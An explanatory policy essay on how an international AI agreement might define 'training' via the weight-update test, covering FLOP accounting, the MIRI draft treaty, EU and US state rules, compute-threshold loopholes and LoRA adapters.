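# Weight updates as the treaty definition of AI training

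## What a treaty needs from a definition of training

Chatbots and most other current artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of stored numbers called weights, or parameters. A developer starts with random weights, then trains the network by having computers adjust them repeatedly until it gives useful outputs. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference.

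Some proposals for international agreements on AI would limit training and leave most inference alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and require monitoring of those above 10²², while letting people continue to use existing AI. An agreement of this kind has to define training, because the limit applies only to what the definition covers.

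One candidate definition is the weight-update test, under which a workload (any job a computer runs) counts as training if and only if it changes a model's weights. This wording follows engineers' usage and is not quoted from a treaty.

### Weights, activations and one training step

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The whole computation from input to output is called a forward pass, and the temporary numbers it produces are called activations. Activations differ for every input, and the computer can discard them once the answer is complete, but it keeps the weights and uses them again for the next input.

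A network with a single weight is enough to show what training adds. Suppose that the model multiplies its input by a weight w, that w is 3, and that the training data contain an example in which the input 2 should give the output 10. The forward pass gives 3 × 2 = 6. Training needs a measure of how wrong this is, the loss L, and a common choice is the square of the difference: (6 − 10)² = 16. The gradient, ∇L, is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Here it is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that a larger w would give a smaller loss. The update rule is

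w ← w − η∇L

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. With η = 0.05 the new weight is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8. The same input now gives 7.6, and the loss has fallen from 16 to 5.76. A second step takes the weight to 4.28, and further steps bring it close to 5, where the output is 10 and the loss is zero.

In a real network the loss depends on all the weights at once, so the gradient is a list with one entry per weight. The computer calculates these entries in a backward pass, which starts from the error at the output and works back layer by layer. An optimizer, the part of the training program that applies the update rule, then changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide a training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, and note that inference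 lacks the last two. The weight-update test depends only on the third phase. A program that stopped after the first two would leave a gradient for every weight in memory but would not change the model.

### How much arithmetic training and inference take

Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes about 2N operations per token and 2ND in total. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), citing earlier work on how models scale, point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. It needs two products for each weight, one to compute the weight's gradient and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. That adds about 4ND operations, so training takes about 6ND, three times as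 many per token as inference.

Both rules are approximate. They leave out the arithmetic by which a model relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. They also leave out the optimizer's arithmetic, which is small because each update covers a large batch of tokens. For models that activate only some of their weights for each token, N is the number of active weights.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which falls between the two limits in the MIRI draft. (For scale, Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4 × 10²⁴.) When the finished model processes a question and answer of 1,000 tokens, it takes 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. Six billion such exchanges use as much compute as the training run, and a service with a hundred million users who each ask ten questions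 a day handles that many in six days.

### Why the agreement needs a line

A plain cap on computation would not work, because a cap low enough to stop a new model from being trained would also shut down a popular service that runs an old one. Counting chips would not be enough either, since the same chips can do both jobs. Scher and colleagues would therefore have monitors first establish whether chips are running existing AIs or training new ones, and Rahman and Tajdari note that this kind of agreement depends on someone being able to tell the two apart.

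Article VII of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let the treaty's agency restrict the connections between chips "in order to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training". If the agency could not get sufficient assurance about how an operator was using its chips, the operator would have to switch them off. A vague definition of training would leave operators unsure which jobs put them at risk of a shutdown, and would make it easier for a dishonest operator to describe a training run as something else.

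### The case for the weight-update test

The weight-update test is close to what engineers already mean by training. Real Python's *training*, an entry in a programmers' reference, defines it as "the process of fitting a model's parameters to data". ApXML's *Introduction to AI Workloads*, a course page, describes inference as a forward pass through a model whose parameters no longer change. Ordinary deployment fits this division well. Developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they release it, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a magazine article. A user's praise for an answer does not change the weights, and when the chatbot Claude appears to remember a user, it is drawing on a separate database. The word "training" can also apply after release. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), an international standard for AI vocabulary, defines continual learning as incremental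 training while a system is in operation.

The one real difference is that the Real Python entry includes a purpose, which is to fit the parameters to data by optimizing some objective, while the weight-update test counts any change to the weights. This makes the test easier to apply, because an inspector can compare two files far more easily than establish why somebody altered one of them. The test also covers changes that few engineers would call learning, such as rounding the weights to save memory.

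Applying the test requires further choices. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) adapted it to recordings of a chip's electric current. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and counted a window as training if and only if it held at least one complete optimizer step. He excluded windows with only part of a step from his detection rates. His training recordings also include some runs that discard every update, so the model ends unchanged. A researcher can settle such points in a sentence on method, but treaty drafters would have to settle them in the text, or parties would dispute them later.

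The other attraction of the test is that an inspector can check a model with fixed weights against a stored copy. The simplest tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the hash. The operator registers the hash of an approved model, and the inspector computes it again at each visit. A matching hash does not show that the chips are running the model stored on the disk. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, addresses this by repeating a chosen job. The operator sends the job's input file and weights to a secure audit environment inside the data centre, where computers rerun the calculation and compare the hash of the result with the one recorded the first time. If the operator had changed the weights in between, the results would generally differ. Small differences can also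 arise without cheating, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats controlling this variation as one of the practical problems to solve.

All this works because a fixed model has one reference copy that stays valid for as long as the model is in service, whereas a model that changes every hour has none. Baker and colleagues distinguish between confirming that declared uses of computing power are what the operator claims and ruling out undeclared ones. A matching hash helps with the first task, but even for a fixed model it can't show whether somebody is training a second copy on other chips. Inspectors would need other means to detect that, such as comparing chip memory with declared work, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI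 Development*.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that an operator who eliminates the weight update to save energy and avoid detection can no longer train the model. This is true almost by definition, but it should not reassure a treaty's members, because training is not the only way to make an AI system more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, lists repeated sampling, longer chains of reasoning and larger ensembles as ways to get more capability out of a model, at a cost that sometimes approaches that of a small training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise warns that such methods can greatly change the risk a model poses without additional training compute.

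The second of these works also summarises four loopholes in compute thresholds that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune an existing model (train it a little further) and stay under the limit, transfer capability from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after its first training run, or use more computation at inference. The first three involve changing weights somewhere, so they still count as training, and better accounting of FLOP could in principle close them. Only the fourth falls outside the definition of training, because it changes no weights.

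### Four questions for each case

Whether the test is good enough depends on cases less tidy than a chatbot with frozen weights. Four questions apply to each of them:

1. Do the words cover the case?
2. Does the system's capability rise?
3. How much compute does the workload use?
4. Could an inspector establish the facts?

It helps to ask these questions separately because their answers can differ. Baker and colleagues note that a technical rule can be fully verifiable and still miss the policy aim behind it, so a yes to the fourth question does not guarantee a yes to the second. The fourth question is about evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and requires that it not compromise the security of the AI system or proprietary information. An operator may be able to see immediately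 that its weights have changed, while a foreign inspector without access to them cannot.

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers activity the treaty has no reason to limit. For example, a student might train a network of 100,000 weights to read handwritten digits, using 60,000 images shown ten times each. This is training under the weight-update test because the weights change. By the 6ND rule, counting each image as one token, it takes about 3.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP, nearly thirty billion times less than the lower limit in the MIRI draft. A definition is under-inclusive if it leaves out activity the treaty was written to limit. The weight-update test would do this if a developer made a model much more dangerous through heavy computation at inference, without changing any weights.

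A threshold helps only with over-inclusion. The definition covers the student's project, but the project is small enough to fall below the threshold, so the over-inclusion burdens nobody. Over-inclusion becomes a problem when the definition covers something both harmless and large, as it might if a service with millions of users changed a few weights while answering. The threshold does not help with under-inclusion, because inspectors count FLOP towards the limit only for workloads that the definition already covers.

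## The wording of one draft treaty and of existing laws

Article II of the MIRI draft defines a training run as any "computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" through "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", and lists examples. The treaty text that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same wording in its Article II. For most workloads this definition gives the same result as the weight-update test, and where the results differ, the difference comes from a single word or phrase.

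### The definition phrase by phrase

"Computational process" covers a job of any size, run by anyone on any chips. It includes training a student's digit-recognition model as well as training a frontier model. The phrase does not specify where one process ends and the next begins, which becomes a problem when inspectors have to add up FLOP.

"Optimizes" is narrower than "changes". Optimizing weights means looking for values that do better by some measure, such as the loss. Adding random noise to every weight would change a model without optimizing it, so it would count as training under the weight-update test but not under the draft. "Optimizes" presumably also covers failed attempts, such as a run whose loss rises because of a bad learning rate. The draft's definition doesn't require anyone to keep the new values, so it seems to cover even Kimpson's training runs that discarded every update.

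The draft explains "parameters" as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", and gives weights and biases as examples. (A bias is a trained number, like a weight, but the network adds it to a sum whatever the input is.) Because these are only examples, other trained numbers could qualify, including small sets of weights that a developer adds to a frozen model. But the explanation mentions only neural networks, while the draft's definition of AI covers almost any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues made that definition broad because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards new kinds of AI that escaped it. But a system without a neural network has no parameters in the draft's sense, so developing it would not be a training run, however much computation it used. Only other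 articles, such as the restrictions on research, would apply. According to the notes on Article II, the agreement would probably need an update if such a system appeared.

The phrase "gradient-based or other search/learning methods" extends the definition beyond the gradient-based training that most developers use. The earlier model, with its single weight of 3, turns the input 2 into 6 when the right answer is 10. A program could try weights of 2.5 and 3.5, find that the squared errors are 25 and 9, and keep 3.5. Repeating this would bring the weight close to 5 without any gradient or backward pass. The draft covers this method because it is still a search for better parameters.

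The draft's examples of training include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play, curriculum training and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. In a search, the developer trains many trial models with different settings and keeps the best. The draft lists the search as one kind of training run, which suggests that all the trials count together. Fifty trials of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP each would then total 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP and need approval, although each alone would be free of oversight. The inclusion of self-play, in which a model improves over many rounds against copies of itself, likewise suggests that the rounds count together.

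### Three thresholds and the exceptions

Under the draft treaty, anyone may conduct a training run below 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, without oversight or approval. Above that threshold, a party must report the run in advance to the treaty's technical body, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China, both physically present, must approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list. No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold, and post-training may not exceed 10²³ FLOP, the Strict Post-training Threshold.

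Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, assuming eight-bit arithmetic and half the chips' peak speed. By the same calculation, 10²³ FLOP would take 73 days. The draft allows groups of up to sixteen such chips outside monitored facilities, so the owner of one such group could pass the lowest threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the highest.

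The draft's limit on post-training covers more models than it was meant to. According to the notes on Article IV, the limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant for AIs that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models whose training had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these would have openly released weights, so nobody could prevent people from using them, but a treaty could prevent people from modifying them heavily. However, the definition of post-training covers any run that follows a model's pre-training, including a new model's. If a developer pre-trains a new model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP and then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²³, the second run breaks the limit as written, even though the total is well below the Strict Threshold. If the drafters want the limit to apply only to models that predate the agreement, they need to put that in the definition.

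Article IV(4) lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exception may allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for one between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can veto an exception. The book's version of *Article IV* requires a two-thirds vote of the council instead.

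These exceptions address over-inclusion by permitting certain activities without narrowing the definition. A company that trains driving software still conducts a training run, and the technical body still monitors its work. This seems safer than excluding vehicles from the definition, which could let a developer escape the treaty by calling its model driving software.

### The clause about prompting

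Article II also defines "methods used to create frontier models". The term covers architectures, optimizers, data curation, training algorithms and post-training, but leaves out methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". This exclusion applies only to that definition, although it could be read as exempting prompting from the whole treaty.

The FLOP limits of Article IV do not use this term. In the book's version it appears in Article VIII, which restricts research into improving such methods. The exclusion therefore lets people keep studying how to write better prompts. Even without the exclusion, prompting would not be a training run, because it does not optimize any parameters.

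The exclusion may not hold for research. Article VIII of the November 2025 draft restricts certain improvements in "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" and does not use the defined term. In the notes to that article, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover advances in inference algorithms as well as training algorithms. Research into a better way of choosing among a thousand answers from a frozen model might therefore be restricted, although running the method in a large data centre would still not count towards any limit in Article IV.

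Scher and colleagues deliberately left inference outside those limits. In the notes on Article VII, they judged that the AIs of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer. They also thought it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. If an AI could cause catastrophic harm through inference alone, they argue, governments would have to control training as well as inference. Models have become considerably more capable since August 2025, so negotiators would have to judge again whether inference could bring superintelligence much closer.

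### Whether successive runs add up

Article IV prohibits "any training run" above a threshold, which suggests that each run counts separately. But the notes on Article II describe the thresholds in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI", which suggests that inspectors should add the runs together.

Whether runs are counted separately or together makes a large difference. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an existing open model ten times, using 9 × 10²² FLOP each time and starting each run from the weights that the previous one produced. Each run stays under the Strict Post-training Threshold, but together they use 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the limit. If runs are counted separately, the developer could also reach that total in a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP without having to report any of them.

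Other parts of the draft narrow this gap. Article V forbids parties to split up groups of chips to escape monitoring, but Article IV has no matching rule against splitting up runs. Article VIII restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the thresholds. That might stop a laboratory from designing such a method, but a developer does not need research to stop a run and start another. The parties could also agree to treat a hundred planned steps as one computational process, as the draft seems to do with hyperparameter searches. However, proving that the steps were planned would be hard, because developers routinely start a new round of fine-tuning to correct faults in the last one.

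Adding up all the training a model has received also causes problems. For existing models, the count would have to start when the agreement enters into force, because many of them are already over 10²⁴ FLOP. If three unrelated companies fine-tune the same open model in turn, each using 4 × 10²² FLOP, the third brings the total to 1.2 × 10²³ and breaks the limit because of work by two companies it may never have dealt with. But if the treaty counted only each company's own runs, a developer could avoid the limit by dividing the work among subsidiaries.

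A better rule would probably count a training run's computation together with all the training its starting parameters had received since the treaty entered into force. Anyone who passed on a model would also have to pass on its running total. Runs below 10²² FLOP are unrestricted and nobody has to record them, so drafters would need either a light duty to record them or a floor below which runs do not count. A low floor would make evasion by many tiny runs impractical. Models that are updated indefinitely would need a special rule, since they would eventually reach any fixed total.

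### Whether attempts count in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model first generates many attempts at a problem, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. A checker scores the attempts, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The weights stay fixed while the model generates a batch of attempts, so generation consists of forward passes and, taken by itself, is inference.

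Generating the attempts a model is trained on can take more computation than the training itself. Suppose a model with 10¹¹ parameters generates 8 × 10¹¹ tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the most useful eighth of them. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the attempts takes 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training on 10¹¹ tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. Training alone stays under the Strict Post-training Threshold, but the whole process uses 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the limit.

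The more natural reading of the draft is that attempts count. Its list of training runs includes reinforcement learning, which has nothing to learn from without attempts. Article IV also requires the advance report to estimate "the total FLOP to be used". An operator could argue, however, that generating text does not optimize any parameters, and could make this argument look stronger by generating the attempts on separate chips, or a month earlier, and storing them. MIRI's companion article, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities and that the thresholds need a more precise definition.

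*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act counts computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital lists synthetic data generation, in which a model produces training material, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. Attempts in reinforcement learning are arguably synthetic data, in which case the recital would also count the computation used for them.

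A treaty could provide that operations used to generate or score data for a training run count towards that run, whether or not the developer uses the data. The words "for a training run" would be necessary because developers also train on conversations with ordinary users. Without those words, all the computation behind a public chatbot might count as training once its owner reused the transcripts. Under this rule, an inspector would have to decide why someone generated the data, which is harder than counting operations, but the size and timing of the job would often make the purpose clear.

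### The European one-third rule

The AI Act uses training compute to decide which companies have legal duties, but does not limit how much anyone may train. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this works. Their indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and that it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. If its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act authoritatively.

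Evidence about what a model does can override the figure of 10²³ FLOP. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that can only transcribe speech. The training exceeds the figure, but the model is not general-purpose because its abilities are narrow. Under the MIRI draft, the same run would need written approval from two governments' inspectors. A treaty could not easily make the same exception as the European rules. MIRI would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but argues that nobody can know them until training ends, when it might be too late.

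Under separate guidance, a company that modifies another's model may become a "provider" with its own legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that a modifier should become a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the one-third rule is a proxy for such a change.

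If the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, one third is 2 × 10²⁴. A company that fine-tunes it becomes a provider if it uses 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but not if it uses 5 × 10²³. The new provider's duties on documentation, training data and copyright cover only its modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the model had systemic risk, the company would take on all the systemic-risk duties.

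According to Freshfields, if a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. For the model in the example, this is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, one-sixtieth of the limit for a modifier that knows the real figure. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask the developer for that figure.

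The first company in the example has no new duties in Europe, but its fine-tuning uses five times what the MIRI draft allows for post-training. The European rule is meant to assign responsibility. A modest change to a very large model leaves it mostly the original developer's work, so it makes sense for the allowance to grow with the model. The same formula would be wrong for a treaty on dangerous capabilities, because it would permit the most additional training on the models that were already most capable.

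### Later training in California and New York

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the bill defined fine-tuning as "adjusting the model weights" of a covered model or its derivative by exposing it to additional data. This is close to the weight-update test, but it also requires that the change come from data.

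Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Less fine-tuning would have created a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies, copies with post-training modifications other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The law would therefore still have applied to a covered model if a company changed only the software around it and not its weights.

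Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the bill would apparently not have counted fine-tuning if the original model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could then have trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuned it with the same amount again and stayed outside the law with a total of 1.8 × 10²⁶.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, closes this gap. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The model with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations would qualify. The MIRI draft could adopt similar language to settle whether successive runs add up, although someone would still have to decide which modifications are "material".

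The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, covered knowledge distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a larger one. Above a minimum cost, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model, even if its own training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### Loopholes and proposed repairs

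When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, the main federal rule in the United States was Executive Order 14110, which required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Donald Trump has since revoked the order, but the four loopholes they describe (fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and extra inference) affect any limit on training compute.

The proposed cut-off for fine-tuning is 15% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning would count towards a threshold only if it exceeded this cut-off, in one run or several together, and then all of it would count. The figure is derived from published scaling data for language models, in which the loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The measured loss varies by about 1%, so a fall of 2% is required to be confident that a model has really improved. Reducing the loss by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15),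 or 1.144, times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%, which is rounded up to 15%.

Applied to DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the various rules take effect at very different points:

| Rule | Amount of fine-tuning | Relative to original training | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Post-training Threshold (Scher and colleagues) | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5% | Prohibited |
| Cut-off by Pistillo and Villalobos | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 15% | Fine-tuning counts towards the threshold |
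| One-third rule (European Commission) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33% | Modifier becomes a provider |
| SB 53 | 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 24 times | Model becomes a frontier model |

The 15% cut-off is practical because it excludes most fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. No regulator could follow every modified model, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

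The cut-off is weaker as a measure of danger. The calculation gives the amount of additional general training needed to detectably improve average loss, while fine-tuning uses selected data to improve particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method, UL2R, that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A treaty that ignored everything below 15% would miss it. The MIRI draft's fixed limit of 10²³ FLOP is stricter for a model of R1's size, but 1% of R1's training compute is only 4 × 10²² FLOP, so the draft would monitor such a run but not prohibit it.

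Model reuse includes distillation and two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained system helps teach a new one, which may surpass its teacher. Reincarnation uses previously trained agents to train a new one faster. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. They suggest that a regulator could either cover every model whose teacher was above the threshold, much as New York's legislature did, or lower the threshold tenfold for models that learned from another model.

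The tenfold figure is well supported for some techniques and doubtful for others. In one experiment, a kickstarted system matched an ordinary one in 9.58 times fewer steps. For distillation, the estimate relies partly on student models being up to ten times smaller than their teachers, but a smaller student may be less capable. The training curves that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce for distilled language models show a saving of 60%, a factor of 2.5.

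Distillation is a serious problem for the MIRI draft because people may keep using old models that took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A developer could have an old model write the training material for a new one. The new model's training run would count, but it is unclear whether the old model's forward passes would. The rule suggested above for reinforcement-learning attempts would also cover these passes, but it would count only the compute used to write the material, not the much larger amount used to train the old model. The inspectors' right to examine the data for any run above 10²² FLOP may be the stronger protection, since it lets them see where the material came from.

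In model expansion, a developer adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger network. This network learns faster than a new one of the same size because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos found savings of 20% to 76% in published experiments, and propose lowering the threshold for expanded models to a half or a fifth of its normal value.

Under the MIRI draft, training an AI that existed before the agreement counts as post-training and is limited to 10²³ FLOP, while training a new AI is limited to 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that doubles the size of an old model could claim that the result is a new AI and that the higher limit applies. One more sentence would prevent this by defining post-training to include any run that starts from previously trained parameters, whatever the developer adds to them.

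The first three repairs adjust how a regulator counts training, while the fourth would also count inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times the ordinary amount of inference can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, a further increase in inference can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. They propose adding the equivalent training compute to a model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP runs with 10¹⁵ FLOP of inference instead of the ordinary 10¹¹. (They call this three factors of ten, although it is four.) They treat the model as if its training had taken 10²⁶ FLOP, which puts it over the European threshold of 10²⁵.

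Pistillo and Villalobos say the example is only illustrative and that the exchange rate could differ between tasks. They also expect some developers to be discouraged because every request becomes more expensive. The added expense matters less to a government with one important problem than to a company with millions of customers.

A training total stays the same after the run ends, but an operator can change the amount of inference from one request to the next. The same weights could be legal on a server that gave short answers and illegal on one that worked a thousand times longer on each question, so inspectors would have to watch every server for as long as the model remained in use.

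## Adapters that leave the original weights alone

California's SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights, but developers often fine-tune a model by freezing its original weights and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, which runs alongside them. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed it because it was too expensive to store and run a separate, fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, for every task.

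### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are tables of numbers. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and ordinary fine-tuning changes the entries of W. With LoRA, W stays fixed and the layer uses

W′ = W + BA

where A and B are much thinner matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, B might have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product then has the same shape as W. The shared dimension, here 16, is the adapter's rank.

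Before training, the program fills A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did without the adapter. In each forward pass, the layer computes Wx and BAx and adds the results. The backward pass computes gradients for A and B, and the optimizer changes only those two matrices.

The matrix W in this example holds 8,192 × 8,192 = 67.1 million numbers. The adapter holds 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144, or 0.39% as many, but BA can still alter every entry of W′. At rank 1, each entry of BA is one number from B multiplied by one number from A, so 16,384 trained numbers determine 67.1 million changes. These changes can't vary independently, though a higher rank gives them more freedom.

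Small adapters take up little storage. Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each GPT-3 task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions took up about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, instead of 35 terabytes.

### Why the compute saving is only a third

LoRA training takes about 4ND operations, compared with 6ND for full training, even though it trains only 0.39% as many numbers. Full training uses six operations per weight per token, and LoRA removes only the two that compute the weight's own gradient. The model still needs all its weights to produce an output, and the error still has to pass back through the frozen matrices to reach the adapters in earlier layers.

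Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, derives the reduction in computation from using LoRA on a single square matrix. If the matrix is n numbers wide and the adapter has rank r, full fine-tuning takes 3n² multiply-and-add steps per token and LoRA takes 2n² + 6nr. For a width of 8,192 and a rank of 16, full fine-tuning takes 201.3 million steps and LoRA takes 135.0 million, or 67% as many. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the article's results, gives the same percentage.

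Measurements roughly agree. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two methods on a small network for robots and reports that LoRA increased the computational load of the forward pass by up to 7.3% and reduced that of the backward pass by 43% to 50%. Hu and colleagues used LoRA on GPT-3 and raised training speed from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens a second per chip, which cut the time per token by a quarter.

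Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on one billion tokens takes 4 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP with LoRA and 4.2 × 10²⁰ without it. Both are far below the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP, which is about 36 times what the LoRA run uses. Based on MIRI's calculation for sixteen H100 chips, the LoRA run would take about five hours. With LoRA, the developer could train on about 36 billion tokens before having to report the run.

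In reinforcement learning the saving can be smaller still, because LoRA doesn't reduce the compute needed to generate attempts. In the earlier example, a model used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to generate attempts and 6 × 10²² FLOP to train on an eighth of them. LoRA would cut the training to 4 × 10²² FLOP, which reduces the total by 9%, from 2.2 × 10²³ to 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

LoRA needs less memory than full fine-tuning because it stores gradients and running averages only for the adapter, rather than for every weight. Hu and colleagues used it to reduce the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. According to Thinking Machines Lab, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, whereas LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. An inspector who looked for training by checking how many chips or how much memory was in use could therefore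 mistake a LoRA run for inference.

### Whether an adapter changes the model's weights

An operator accused of unreported training could produce the base model's file and show that its hash still matches the registered one. The operator would argue that no training took place under the weight-update test, because every weight in that file is unchanged and the adapter is a separate file loaded alongside it.

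This argument depends on using "the model" to mean the base model alone. The network that ran during training consisted of W, A and B together. A and B are weights like any others, because the network multiplies activations by them, an optimizer adjusted them, and they keep their values from one request to the next. If the adapter isn't part of the model, then customers aren't using "the model" either, and an inspector learns little about the system they do use by checking that the model's hash is unchanged. Because Wx + BAx equals (W + BA)x, a frozen model with an adapter gives the same outputs, apart from rounding, as a model whose own weights have changed from W to W + BA.

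The operator's argument is weaker under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft covers any process that optimizes "an AI's parameters", and it defines an AI as a computational system that performs tasks. The adapter is part of that system. The matrices A and B also fit the draft's explanation of parameters, because they specify how information moves through the network. The draft also lists fine-tuning as a kind of training run.

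The operator has a more promising argument about which limit applies. An adapter for an old model starts from random numbers and zeros, so the operator could call the result a new AI, as could a developer that expands an old model. It could then claim the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP instead of the 10²³ FLOP limit for post-training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this would raise the allowance from about 360 billion tokens to 3.6 trillion. The broader definition of post-training suggested earlier should therefore also cover runs in which previously trained parameters are part of the network but stay fixed.

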